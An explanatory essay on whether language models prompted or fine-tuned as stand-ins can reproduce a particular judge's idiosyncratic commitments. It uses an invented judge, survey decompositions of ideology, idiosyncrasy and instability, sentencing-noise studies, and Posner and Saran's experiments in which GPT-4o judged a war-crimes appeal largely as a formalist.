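# Can AI models reproduce the personal value commitments behind professional judgement?

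## What the question asks

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, and people have begun to use them for work that used to require professional judgement. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, gives two examples. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for settling disputes, and a US federal appeals judge asked a model whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In uses like these, the model gives the kind of answer a competent professional might give. It is harder to say whether it could give the answer a particular professional would give, because professionals draw on their general outlooks and on individual convictions that come from their own lives, as well as on training and rules.

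Ellen Dolan is an invented judge on a state appeals court. She votes conservatively on nearly everything. She upholds long sentences, enforces contracts as written and sides with employers against unions. But she sides with tenants against landlords. A landlord evicted her family when she was eleven. She has never mentioned this in an opinion, and her reasons in tenancy cases concern defective notices and unreturned deposits, as any other judge's might. A *stand-in* is a model that someone uses in place of a person or group to predict, advise or decide. The question is whether prompting or training can produce a stand-in for Dolan that reproduces both her general conservatism and her exception for tenants.

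### Outlook, conviction and chance

Political scientists have worked out the necessary distinctions for ordinary citizens, and these apply well enough to judges. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, define *ideology* as whatever an observer could predict about a person's position on one issue from her positions on others, given how positions usually go together in the population. A person can have ideology in this thin sense without holding a theory of the state or belonging to a party. Dolan has plenty of it, since someone who had read only her opinions on sentencing could usually guess her vote in a union case.

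Epstein, Martin and Quinn observe in *Measuring Political Preferences* (2023) that almost all theories of judicial behaviour give political preferences a key role. This doesn't necessarily mean that ideological judges reason badly. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decision making, describes lenient and severe judges as preferring different kinds of error. In a bail case, a severe judge, typically a conservative, will jail some people who would have committed no crime in order to release fewer who would. A lenient judge accepts the opposite error, and no judge can avoid both. Dolan leans towards severity when reviewing a bail decision but towards leniency in an eviction, where she would rather leave a tenant in a home he has no right to than evict a tenant who has a right to stay.

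Her leaning towards tenants in evictions is an *idiosyncratic commitment*, a stable position on a narrow matter that the person's ideology does not predict. An observer who knew all her other votes would expect a conservative like her to side with the landlord. (Someone could build a conservative case for tenants, perhaps from the sanctity of the home, but the observer is going by the positions that conservatives usually take.) Her leaning is also too consistent to be chance. If the same appeal came back next year with the names changed, she would vote for the tenant again, and she would probably do the same in a kind of tenancy dispute she had never seen before.

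*Instability* is variation in one person's answers to the same question on different occasions. Dolan's answers have some instability too. When the question is whether a planning board gave proper notice of a hearing, she might affirm in March and reverse in October on the same papers, only because she read a different brief last. Researchers disagree about what causes such changes. Lauderdale and colleagues list error, answers that people assemble from whatever comes to mind, effectively random answers, and some real changes of mind.

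*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a book on British voters, argues that people form meaningful opinions on different sets of issues, and that the combinations often follow no ideology. Whether voters have real opinions and whether those opinions are ideological are two separate, old disputes. Anyone who confuses them will dismiss a vote that doesn't fit the voter's outlook as noise, and miss the commitment behind it. Dolan, as a judge, has opinions that combine in this way. A single vote from her could not show this, but repeated questions let a researcher separate the three components statistically.

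Ideology and idiosyncrasy are both relative to a population. If most conservative judges sided with tenants, Dolan's tenancy votes would count as ideology, though nothing about her had changed. The eviction explains her commitment but is not part of the definition. A judge with the same votes and no known history behind them would have the same commitment, and another child of an evicted family might grow up to favour landlords, or to have no view. Biography is therefore weak evidence of someone's convictions, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reproduce a person by describing her.

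### Formalist and realist judging

A judge's understanding of her job affects how much room she leaves for her convictions. A *formalist* judge decides by legal rules and precedent alone. A *realist* judge is also moved by policy, morality or sympathy, and may depart from the law when it leads to a result she thinks wrong. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, treat the difference as a matter of degree. A judge can be influenced by both a precedent and sympathy for a defendant, and judges weigh the two differently. The American Legal Realists of the early twentieth century made a stronger claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, they held that in most cases that reach litigation, the legitimate legal reasons do not determine a single outcome, so something else must explain the decision, often a judgement of fairness. Where fairness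 also leaves the outcome open, the explanation must include facts about the judge herself, such as her personality, her class, or an event in her upbringing like a childhood eviction.

A judge's formalism is separate from her politics. A strict formalist with Dolan's childhood would rule for the landlord whenever the lease and the statute favoured the landlord, and so would a liberal strict formalist. Dolan's commitment can show only because she decides tenancy cases as something of a realist, though she writes like a formalist. The moral and political attitudes that social scientists use to explain decisions do not appear in the text of judicial opinions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and are often hard to detect. This is a problem for anyone building a stand-in for a judge, because opinions are the obvious material to build it from. In a lecture reported by the University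 of Chicago Law School, Posner calls the formal reasoning in opinions the "official story" of law. That reasoning may be one reason why unmodified models mostly judged like formalists in the experiments that Posner and Saran ran.

### How people shape a language model

Developers *pretrain* a language model on a very large body of other people's writing, adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026), an essay that explains the technology to lawyers, gives the example of "Once upon a", which a model will probably complete with "time". The same process, repeated word after word, can produce a judicial opinion. Developers usually add some randomness to the choice of words, so the same question can receive different answers on different runs. Judges differ partly because they have lived different lives, whereas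 repeated runs of one model on the same materials differ, as Posner and Saran point out, purely by chance. Those runs are therefore more like repeated decisions by one inconsistent judge than decisions by many judges.

Users can steer a trained model by *prompting*, which means writing the instructions and other material it responds to. Posner and Saran told their model that it was an appeals judge at an international war crimes tribunal, which gave it a role but no particular character. A *persona prompt* describes a person and asks the model to answer as that person. A persona prompt for Dolan might give her age, her court and her general record, and perhaps mention the eviction. *Few-shot prompting* adds a handful of example answers to the input, such as six past appeals with her vote in each. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts only as long as the text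 remains in the input.

*Fine-tuning* does change the weights. A developer trains an existing model further on a chosen, usually small, set of examples, such as every opinion Dolan has signed. The result is in effect a new model, which can behave differently even when no prompt mentions her.

### Two demands on a stand-in

A stand-in for Dolan has to be coherent across issues, because her outlook is the best guide to her vote in cases on which she has never ruled. It also has to depart from that coherence where she does, and those points are hard to identify. Suppose Dolan has no sympathy for a supermarket chain in a dispute with its landlord, and rules for the bank when a homeowner faces foreclosure. A stand-in that favours everyone at risk of losing a home has then learnt a broader conviction than hers, while one that favours tenants only when the facts resemble her family's has learnt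 a narrower one.

An overall score can hide all of this. If tenancy appeals make up 4% of her cases, a stand-in that reproduces her ideology perfectly but not her commitment will still agree with her at least 96% of the time.

The two demands may also pull against each other. A learner that sees a few of someone's positions can infer a general outlook and fill in the remaining positions from it, and positions come in familiar bundles often enough for this to pay. With Dolan it goes wrong, and a toy calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose there are only two kinds of judge, equally common. Liberals side with the tenant in 70 per cent of tenancy appeals and conservatives in 30 per cent. A learner that sees Dolan side with three tenants in a row multiplies the odds that she is a liberal by 7/3 each time, which gives

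$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7$$

or nearly 13 to 1. It will now expect liberal votes from her on bail and unions. Add ten conservative votes on other matters, each of them equally strong evidence in the opposite direction, and the odds swing to about 377 to 1 that she is a conservative. The learner then gives her roughly a 30 per cent chance of siding with the next tenant, although she has sided with every tenant so far.

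So when the learner has few examples, a person's commitment on one subject distorts its estimate of their general outlook, and as examples accumulate, that estimate overrides the commitment. Both errors occur even though the arithmetic is correct, because the learner cannot represent a conviction specific to one person and one subject.

A learner that readily credits people with convictions will also make some up. A conservative judge on this imaginary bench has a 2.7 per cent chance of siding with three tenants in a row by luck. If the learner searches twenty subjects, with three votes on each, it will find at least one such run against type in about two-fifths of the judges who have no special convictions. Real language models are far more complicated, and only experiments can settle how strongly they fill in a person's outlook, but the tendency to do so does not depend on the details of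 the model.

### Whose commitments

Everything so far has assumed that the aim is to imitate one named person. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes an attempt to do this by training specialist models on the past decisions of identified judges and a generalist model on similar cases from many judges. Researchers can then give all the models the same case and compare the outcomes, which would be hard to do with the judges themselves. A specialist model succeeds if it agrees with its particular judge, both on subjects she rarely handles and on her usual ones.

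A researcher might care instead about the variety within a profession. The simulated bench as a whole then has to contain convictions like Dolan's about as often as the real bench does, and alongside the same kinds of outlook, but no single simulated judge has to match her. Social scientists attempt something similar in "silicon sampling", where a model answers survey questions in place of human respondents. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which considers whether models can simulate ordinary people's judgements of what is reasonable, warns that the models have a majoritarian bias that may marginalise minority views. An idiosyncratic commitment is likely to be a minority view even among people who share the holder's outlook, so it would be highly vulnerable to such a bias. Comparing totals may not reveal the loss. If 40 out of 100 judges side with a tenant on both the real and simulated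 benches, the averages agree even if the simulated 40 are all liberals and none of them resembles Dolan.

Developers can also give a model commitments of its own, with no human original to compare it with. They already do this in a general way. Caputo describes how researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow human requests and values, instil principles such as helpfulness and fairness, so that a model might withhold a recipe for anthrax even when the recipe is the most probable continuation of the text. He compares the model to a judge whose precedents support more than one result and who must choose between them by justice, policy or principle. Helpfulness and fairness apply to every subject, but a commitment like Dolan's would apply in one area of law and conflict with the model's other leanings, and the model would have no life experience to explain why it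 was there. Experiments could show whether the model kept to the commitment, but not whether it was the right one to install. To settle that, somebody would have to decide whose values should guide the model, a question Caputo also asks about judges.

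## Measuring a person's commitments apart from ideology and chance

Political scientists separate conviction from ideology and chance by treating every answer as a sum. In the model that Lauderdale and colleagues use, a response starts as a position on a continuous scale, and the researcher sees only which of the available options that position falls into. With the issue average written out separately, the position of person $i$ on issue $j$ at occasion $t$ is

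$$y^*_{ijt} = \alpha_j + \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the average position on the issue, and $\theta_i$ is the person's ideology, a single number on a left-to-right scale. The loading $\beta_j$ measures how much ideology matters on that issue, and is close to zero where liberals and conservatives answer alike. The term $\nu_{ij}$ is specific to one person on one issue and stays the same across occasions. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ijt}$, changes with each occasion.

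These figures for Ellen Dolan in tenancy appeals are invented, and positive numbers favour the landlord. Her bench leans slightly towards landlords (0.2). She is well to the right ($\theta = 1.5$) and ideology matters moderately in these cases ($\beta = 0.4$), which adds 0.6. Her personal term is −2.0, which brings her steady position to −1.2. If the occasion term has a standard deviation of 0.6, she will side with the landlord about 2 per cent of the time. Without the personal term, her steady position would be +0.8 and she would side with the landlord about 91 per cent of the time.

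A researcher who asks each question once can estimate ideology, because it shows up across many questions. She can't divide what is left over, since $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ reach her already added together. A lifelong sympathy and a bad morning would explain Dolan's vote for a tenant equally well. When the researcher asks again, the chance part changes and the conviction comes back, so whatever the two leftovers have in common must be conviction:

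$$\operatorname{Cov}(\nu_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij1},\; \nu_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij2}) = \operatorname{Var}(\nu_{ij})$$

Comparing a person's answers from two occasions works only if the occasions are independent. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it to be consistent will seem to have a conviction, and someone who has changed her mind will seem erratic. A third round of questions helps distinguish changes of mind from erratic answers, because a real change makes answers from neighbouring rounds more alike than answers from the first and third.

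### What citizens' answers are made of

Lauderdale and colleagues used data from the political scientist David Broockman, who asked 1,137 Americans 13 policy questions in January 2014. In late February, 513 of them answered the questions again. Each question offered specific policies, with the status quo in the middle and the median positions of the two parties on either side. This reduced the risk that people who wanted the same policy would choose different answers.

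Averaged across issues, ideology accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, idiosyncratic preferences for 42 per cent and instability for 45 per cent, but the shares differed widely between issues. Views on Medicare were the most ideological. Views on immigration were stable, but a person's other views hardly predicted them. Answers about unions were both unstable and unrelated to ideology, and many respondents may have had no real view.

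Lauderdale and colleagues also refitted the model without the personal term. The share attributed to ideology rose only from 14 to 18 per cent, leaving about 82 per cent attributed to chance. A model without this term therefore attributes a little of the effect of personal convictions to ideology and most of it to chance.

The shares also set limits on prediction. When the components are independent, the correlation between one component and the whole answer is the square root of that component's share of the variance. Someone who knew a person's ideology perfectly, and nothing else about her, could therefore predict her position on a typical issue with a correlation of

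$$\sqrt{1/7} \approx 0.38$$

Someone who also knew her convictions would reach

$$\sqrt{4/7} \approx 0.76$$

Her own answers on two occasions correlate at 4/7, or about 0.57. This correlation is calculated without taking a square root because chance affects both answers, whereas it would not affect a perfect record of her stable views.

Correlations on an unseen scale are easier to interpret as agreement rates. Suppose that the question has two answers and that half the population gives each. Under the model's assumption of normal distributions, a correlation of $r$ then becomes an agreement rate of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. The person's ideology predicts her answer correctly 62 per cent of the time, and all her stable views together predict it 77 per cent of the time. She repeats her own earlier answer 69 per cent of the time. A good stand-in could thus match her next answer more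 often than her last answer does, but it couldn't do better than 77 per cent because the remaining variation is due to chance.

These figures depend on who answers and on how the researcher describes ideology. The table gives the shares Lauderdale and colleagues estimated and the correlations that follow from them. In the last three rows, the idiosyncratic share is what remains after subtracting the other two.

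| | Ideology | Idiosyncrasy | Instability | Correlation from ideology alone | Correlation from all stable views | Correlation between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, in sevenths | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| All respondents, two ideological dimensions | 24% | 31% | 45% | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Low political knowledge | 12% | 37% | 51% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
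| High political knowledge | 23% | 39% | 38% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Adding a second ideological dimension increased ideology's share and reduced idiosyncrasy's by the same amount, leaving instability unchanged. Some of what looks like personal conviction on a left-right scale is a shared outlook that the scale can't represent, such as being economically left-wing and socially conservative. Each further dimension would presumably reclassify a little more idiosyncrasy as ideology. The 3/7 attributed to idiosyncrasy therefore depends on a very simple measure of ideology. An AI stand-in given a richer description of someone's outlook might recover part of that 3/7 without learning each of her convictions separately.

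People who knew more about politics were more ideological and more stable in their views than people who knew less, but about equally idiosyncratic. Knowledge seems to increase the role of ideology and reduce the role of chance, while leaving the amount of private conviction about the same.

All of this describes a population. Lauderdale and colleagues say they aren't interested in the size of the personal term for any one respondent, but that is what a stand-in for a particular person has to reproduce. Their shares do indicate how much evidence that would take. For the average citizen, conviction and chance have equal variance. Once ideology is accounted for, the average of $k$ independent answers on an issue correlates with the person's conviction at $\sqrt{k/(k+1)}$, which is 0.71 for one answer, 0.89 for four and 0.95 for nine. The researcher has to collect these answers separately for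 every issue, because answers on other subjects are little help in estimating a conviction that ideology doesn't predict.

Stable idiosyncratic answers may not reflect conviction, since a respondent who misreads a question the same way twice would also give them. Later work by the same three political scientists makes this less likely to be the main explanation. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, which used British panel surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, found that idiosyncratic opinions were widespread and significantly shaped people's political choices. Misread questions would be unlikely to have that effect. The paper also found some support for the rival accounts that voters' opinions follow ideology and that most voters have few meaningful opinions beyond those they copy from their party.

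### From citizens to judges

There are good reasons to doubt that judges' answers divide between ideology, conviction and chance as citizens' do. On the questions that Broockman also put to state legislators, ideology accounted for 55 per cent of the variation among legislators and 15 per cent among citizens. Judges probably fall somewhere above citizens, since they know a great deal about public affairs and many owe their posts to politicians. The legislators answered only once, so it is unknown how much of the other 45 per cent is conviction and how much is chance. If it split evenly, predictions from ideology alone would correlate with legislators' answers at 0.74, and adding convictions would raise that to 0.88. Convictions would therefore add much less for such a professional than for citizens, for whom they raise the correlation from 0.38 to 0.76.

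The subject matter makes the comparison harder. Lauderdale and colleagues expect both stable components to shrink and instability to grow on less prominent issues. Defective eviction notices are obscure to most citizens, but Dolan has ruled on them for years. Judges also answer about particular cases, under law that sometimes leaves them no choice. Appeals judges often choose only between affirming and reversing, while citizens choose among several policies. Having fewer options should make judges look steadier. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the survey options into left, status quo and right, ideology's share rose to 20 per cent, entirely at the expense of instability, because people were surer which direction policy should move than how far.

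Researchers who study courts usually use a similar equation, the *ideal-point model*. It gives each judge a position on a scale, called an ideal point, and each case a dividing line. Researchers then estimate the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. The usual version has no personal term, so Dolan's tenancy votes would count as errors. One remedy is to let a judge's ideal point vary by area of law, as Benjamin Lauderdale and Tom Clark did for the US Supreme Court in 2012. Their model predicted votes better than one in which justices' positions changed only over time, and the justice in the middle of the Court differed between areas of law. This is good evidence that a single left-right position doesn't fully explain a justice's votes. But the model's positions still cover whole areas of law, and a commitment may be much narrower.

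The shortage of votes makes narrower estimates difficult. The Supreme Court hears fewer than 100 cases a year, so each justice casts few votes on most subjects. Any estimate then has to draw on the justice's votes on related subjects, which tends to understate an exception like Dolan's. The federal appeals courts offer far more material. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, used a language model to classify about 440,000 published opinions, from 1892 to 2025, by subject, type of litigant and liberal or conservative direction. They also attach three standard ideology scores to the judges, based respectively on the politics of the appointing president and home-state senators, campaign contributions, and experts' evaluations. All three place a judge on a general scale, so any search for commitments has to start with the votes.

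Errors in classifying those votes can look like inconsistency in the judge. The model's codes for ideological direction matched human coders' about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that the human codes are right and that the model's errors fall at random. Two votes that really went the same way will then get the same code only

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

or 68 per cent of the time. A perfectly consistent judge would look about as changeable as the average citizen in Broockman's survey. The damage is smaller when researchers average over many votes, which they can do for a judge's ideology more easily than for her view of tenants.

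### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Psychologists have approached the same problem from the side of unwanted disagreement. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, the book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, start from judges who sentence the same offenders. *Level noise* is the difference in judges' average severity. *Pattern noise* is what remains when judges would rank the cases differently, perhaps because one of them is especially hard on repeat offenders. *Occasion noise* is the variation in one judge's decisions from day to day, from tiredness or mood for example. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to cancer doctors who plan radiation treatment, gives the book's equation as

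$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

with occasion noise as a part of pattern noise. (Whether anyone should try to remove such variation is a separate matter.)

In this scheme, pattern noise would include Dolan's sympathy for tenants, but also much ordinary ideology. If conservatives are harsher on robbers and liberals on fraudsters, a conservative judge and a liberal judge will rank a robber and a fraudster differently, as anyone who knew their politics could predict. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise reflects individuals' values and is often the largest source of noise. But because it includes ideology, its size gives only an upper limit on idiosyncratic commitment.

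The sentencing study behind the book, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), allows rough estimates of this. It reports interviews with 264 federal trial judges in late 1979, and its main analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge sentenced the same sixteen imaginary offenders, half of them for bank robbery and half for fraud. The researchers balanced the other facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, to separate the effect of each. The average prison term was seven years. Sibony and Sunstein put the difference between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years.

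The facts of the cases explained 45 per cent of the variation in prison terms, and differences in judges' general severity explained 21 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent came from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Most of this, 22.8 percentage points, arose because judges gave different weight to the same fact. Pattern noise, which includes these differences in weighting, was therefore at least as large as level noise, the differences in general severity. It was larger still for fines, where judges' different reactions to the amount of money involved explained 36 per cent of the variation.

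Judges disagreed about prison most, by far, over robbery versus fraud (11.7 points), followed by the offender's record (4.8). Age, role in the crime, and the choice between a guilty plea and a trial contributed between 1.0 and 1.5 points each. A rough check suggests that these small figures may be due to chance alone. Sixteen sentences from one judge allow fifteen independent comparisons. The six that Clancy and colleagues list account for 22.8 points, which leaves about 11 points for the other nine, or 1.2 each. Judges' disagreements about age, role and plea were about as large as that average. Their disagreement about robbery and fraud was nearly ten times as large, but it is also the kind of disagreement that a judge's politics might explain.

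The interviews can't show how much of the pattern would have appeared again on another day. Clancy and colleagues deliberately did not study how a single judge's sentences change over time. They found that judges who gave a fact a lot of weight in sentencing also tended to rate it as important later in the interview, with some correlations above 0.9. This rules out pure carelessness, but a passing mood could have affected both measurements because they came from one conversation of about ninety minutes.

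There is also some evidence that the disagreement came from broad ideas about punishment. When the researchers asked the judges what each sentence was for, a majority named the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback later reviewed research on federal sentencing before the guidelines and found persuasive evidence that differences in judges' sentencing philosophies were the main source of unwarranted disparity. Such a philosophy is a general outlook, much closer to ideology than to a conviction about one narrow matter.

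Experiments with imaginary offenders, each described by seven facts, are open to criticism because the judges have nothing at stake and real files contain far more information. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett's *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2026) addresses both problems by comparing the sentences that 232 candidates wrote for the same defendant in a Polish exam for early-career judges. The candidates worked for 390 minutes from a court file of more than 100 pages, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 per cent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. The candidates clearly disagreed even after careful reading. But one case on one day cannot show whether a candidate who chose prison was severe in general, severe about that offence or unusually severe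 that day.

Real panels have the opposite advantage, since the same judges vote together on many cases. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) summarises Henrik Sigstad's study of more than 2,900 cases from five courts, including the US Supreme Court and appeals courts in Norway and Brazil. In up to half of the cases that divided the judges, a generally stricter judge voted more leniently than a generally more lenient colleague. The judges who voted for severity were still stricter on average than those who did not, but general severity predicted individual votes poorly. That would be true whether the exceptions came from convictions, a second dimension of ideology or chance.

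A single judge's record can make a personal commitment seem more likely. TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done*, an analysis of federal sentencing records, describes a Judge Ellis in Alexandria, Virginia, whose sentences overall were among the higher ones on his court, but whose average for white-collar offenders was the lowest among his colleagues. That comparison involved only 11 white-collar offenders, but five years of records showed a similar pattern, which is less likely to be due to chance. A researcher would still want to know whether other severe judges make the same exception. If they do, it would count as part of a shared outlook.

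Some of the disagreement between judges may have nothing to do with values. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied Canadian judges who decide refugee claims, using a second round of review to assess the first. Judges with the same approval rate disagreed about 13 per cent of claimants. Equal approval rates rule out differences in severity, so the disagreement could reflect personal values. It could also reflect ability, since the judges Norris rated as more consistent were very largely the ones lawyers rated as more able. A judge who misunderstands evidence from one country will consistently differ from her colleagues on claims from that country. The equation would record her mistake as an idiosyncratic preference, and a stand-in trained on her decisions would learn to repeat it.

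How often judges contradict themselves is harder to measure, because real courts rarely present the same case twice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) instead pairs similar bail cases that came before the same judge. Most judges made the same decision in 60 to 80 per cent of pairs. If both outcomes are equally common, the earlier formula converts those rates to correlations of about 0.31 and 0.81, a range that includes the 0.57 for citizens. These judges are probably more consistent than the figures suggest, because a judge who released one defendant and held another may have noticed a difference between the cases that the researchers' data left out. The three shares cannot be calculated for judges from the studies described here, because none of them both repeated identical questions to judges and measured their ideology.

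Judgements in other professions can be noisier still. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that when experts graded published research, the choice of assessor explained 60 per cent of the variation in grades, while the paper being graded explained only 8 per cent. The assessors differed systematically, so an author's grade depended heavily on who happened to read the paper.

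### Does experience produce commitments?

In the story about Dolan, an eviction in childhood made her favour tenants. The story contains two causal claims, that something about Dolan changes the outcome of tenancy cases and that it came from the eviction. Courts that assign cases at random provide good evidence for claims of the first kind. If two judges on the same court receive similar cases and decide them differently over many years, the judges are responsible for the difference. Random assignment of cases can't test the second claim, because judges' childhood experiences are not assigned at random.

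For *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, Mahari and Lera (2024) collected 112,312 civil cases from US federal trial courts. In more than 99 per cent of their tests, they found no sign that particular judges received unusual mixtures of case types. Plaintiffs won about a quarter of the cases overall, but one judge ruled for the plaintiff in 107 of 158 cases and another in 20 of 330. Almost 40 per cent of judges had a plaintiff win rate that differed significantly from the average, though some of these differences reflect the region and period in which a judge sat.

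Mahari and Lera then tested whether the cases a judge cites early in her career predict the outcomes of her later cases. American judges must support their reasoning with earlier cases but have some freedom in choosing them. For each judge, the researchers counted her citations of each well-known case during the first tenth of her own cases, and compressed the counts into 30 numbers. They trained a classifier to predict from those numbers who would win her later cases, controlling for date and region, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The classifier's highest-confidence predictions were right more than 65 per cent of the time, about as good as predictions from biographical facts such as the judge's party, gender, workload and past win rate.

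The study then tested whether this held for individual judges, using 224 who had enough later cases. The classifier did significantly better than guessing for 22 of them and significantly worse for two. With 224 tests, some of the 22 results would be expected by chance. Correcting for this left between 6 and 8 per cent of the judges, or roughly 13 to 18 people.

This small group may leave out many judges with personal commitments. The classifier predicts whether plaintiffs win across every kind of civil case, so it detects a general leaning and would barely detect a judge like Dolan, who departs from her outlook on only one subject. It also misses any leaning that a judge's early citations don't reveal. Still, the result shows that some judges have a leaning early on and keep it. Mahari and Lera conclude that such leanings form before appointment or soon after it.

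The meaning of the citations is less clear. Judges who often cited *Celotex* and *Anderson*, two 1986 Supreme Court decisions about motions to end cases before trial, tended to have low plaintiff win rates. Legal scholars consider both decisions helpful to defendants, so frequent citation may reflect a judge's sympathy for defendants, but it may equally reflect working in a court where lawyers file many such motions. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that a judge's court is probably a confounder. They control for the 12 regional circuits but not the 94 trial courts, and random assignment makes cases comparable only within one court.

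Testing whether experience causes a commitment requires an experience that happens more or less by chance. The best-known attempt uses the sex of judges' children. Parents have some control over how many children they have but hardly ever choose their sex, so in 2015 Adam Glynn and Maya Sen compared US appeals judges who had the same number of children. Those with daughters voted in a more feminist direction on gender issues than those with only sons, and the difference came mainly from male judges appointed by Republican presidents. A man who votes conservatively except on gender cases looks much like Dolan, but the relevant experience is having a daughter rather than the eviction.

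The comparison has weak points. Some parents keep having children until they have a boy, or a girl, so the number of children depends partly on the children's sex, and holding that number constant can bring back some of the bias this was meant to remove. An effect concentrated in one group of judges also rests on fewer people than the whole sample, and needs confirmation from other courts and periods. Even if the result is correct, it is an average, so it doesn't show which fathers of daughters shifted their votes a lot and which didn't shift at all. The result supports the general idea that private life can shift votes on a related subject, but it doesn't justify inferring a particular judge's views from his family.

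The influence of judges' earlier careers is harder to isolate, because lawyers choose their jobs. Suppose former public defenders give shorter sentences than former prosecutors. Working with defendants may have made them more lenient, or they may have become public defenders because they already thought sentences were too long. Whoever appointed them may also have wanted lenient judges and treated the job as a sign of leniency. Randomly assigning cases would show that these judges sentence differently, but not why. A researcher could begin to separate the explanations by following the same lawyers before and after a change of job, or by finding jobs that went to one of two similar applicants largely by luck.

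Someone who has hundreds of Dolan's votes can ignore the cause, but with only her life story they would need to know how many conservative judges who were evicted as children favour tenants. No study described here comes close to providing that number.

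## What an unmodified model does in the professional's role

Anyone building a stand-in for Ellen Dolan has to start with a model that has no information about her but already judges cases in a particular way. Posner and Saran have studied that way of judging most closely. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that American judges and law students had already decided in an experiment. They did not change the model's weights, and at first they told it only what its job was.

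### The war-crimes appeal

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had adapted the appeal from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the army's crimes. The one legal question in his appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his support towards the crimes.

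Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant in a 2 × 2 design, which gave four versions of the case. Some participants received an earlier decision of the tribunal under which the prosecution did not have to prove this, so the precedent favoured affirming the conviction. The others received one under which it did, so the precedent favoured reversal. Neither precedent was binding, though a formalist would normally follow it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The most informative version combines Horvat with the precedent for affirming, because the law then favours affirming the conviction while sympathy favours reversing it.

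Each of 31 US federal judges decided one version within an hour, and 91 law students also took part. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version, 100 times in all. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of them, but it received the agreed facts and both sides' briefs in full. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

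| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Affirming | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Horvat (sympathetic) | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Changing the precedent shifted GPT-4o's affirmance rate by 22 percentage points and the students' by about 31, both in the direction the law suggested. The defendant's character made little difference to either. The judges affirmed 93 per cent of Vuković's convictions but only 56 per cent of Horvat's, and showed no sign of following the precedent. Most of the disagreement between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row of the table, where the model always affirmed and most judges reversed.

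These judges were twice as likely to affirm Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured reversing it. This is a very odd result, and Posner and Saran suggest that the small sample, about eight judges per version, may explain it. GPT-4o wasn't a perfect formalist either, since it affirmed 76 per cent of convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. It may have learned from legal texts that appeals courts usually affirm.

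The judges' written reasons did not reveal what moved them. No judge mentioned sympathy, and neither did the students or GPT-4o. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, and the judges did so in 61 per cent of theirs. Three judges wrote reasons for affirming and then voted to reverse, a kind of mistake GPT-4o never made.

### Prompts that asked for a more human judge

Posner and Saran then tried several prompts to bring GPT-4o closer to the judges. They measured success by the gap between the model's affirmance rate and the judges' rate, averaged over the four versions. In the original experiment the gap was 21 points.

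One prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm, rather than to decide the case itself. It answered 18 in three versions and 17 in the fourth, so neither the law nor the defendant made any real difference, and the gap grew slightly to 23 points. Another prompt told the model that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should do so too. This produced the smallest gap, 18 points, but only because GPT-4o stopped following the precedent, which the judges hadn't followed either. It still did not treat Horvat more leniently, and its explanations typically mentioned his later good works only to dismiss them.

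In their next attempt, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide whether trapped cavers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. They asked how each judge would rule on Horvat's appeal in the version where GPT-4o had always affirmed. It predicted that the two judges who look only at legal materials would affirm, the two moved by morality or policy would reverse, and the fifth, who can't make up his mind in Fuller's story, would abstain.

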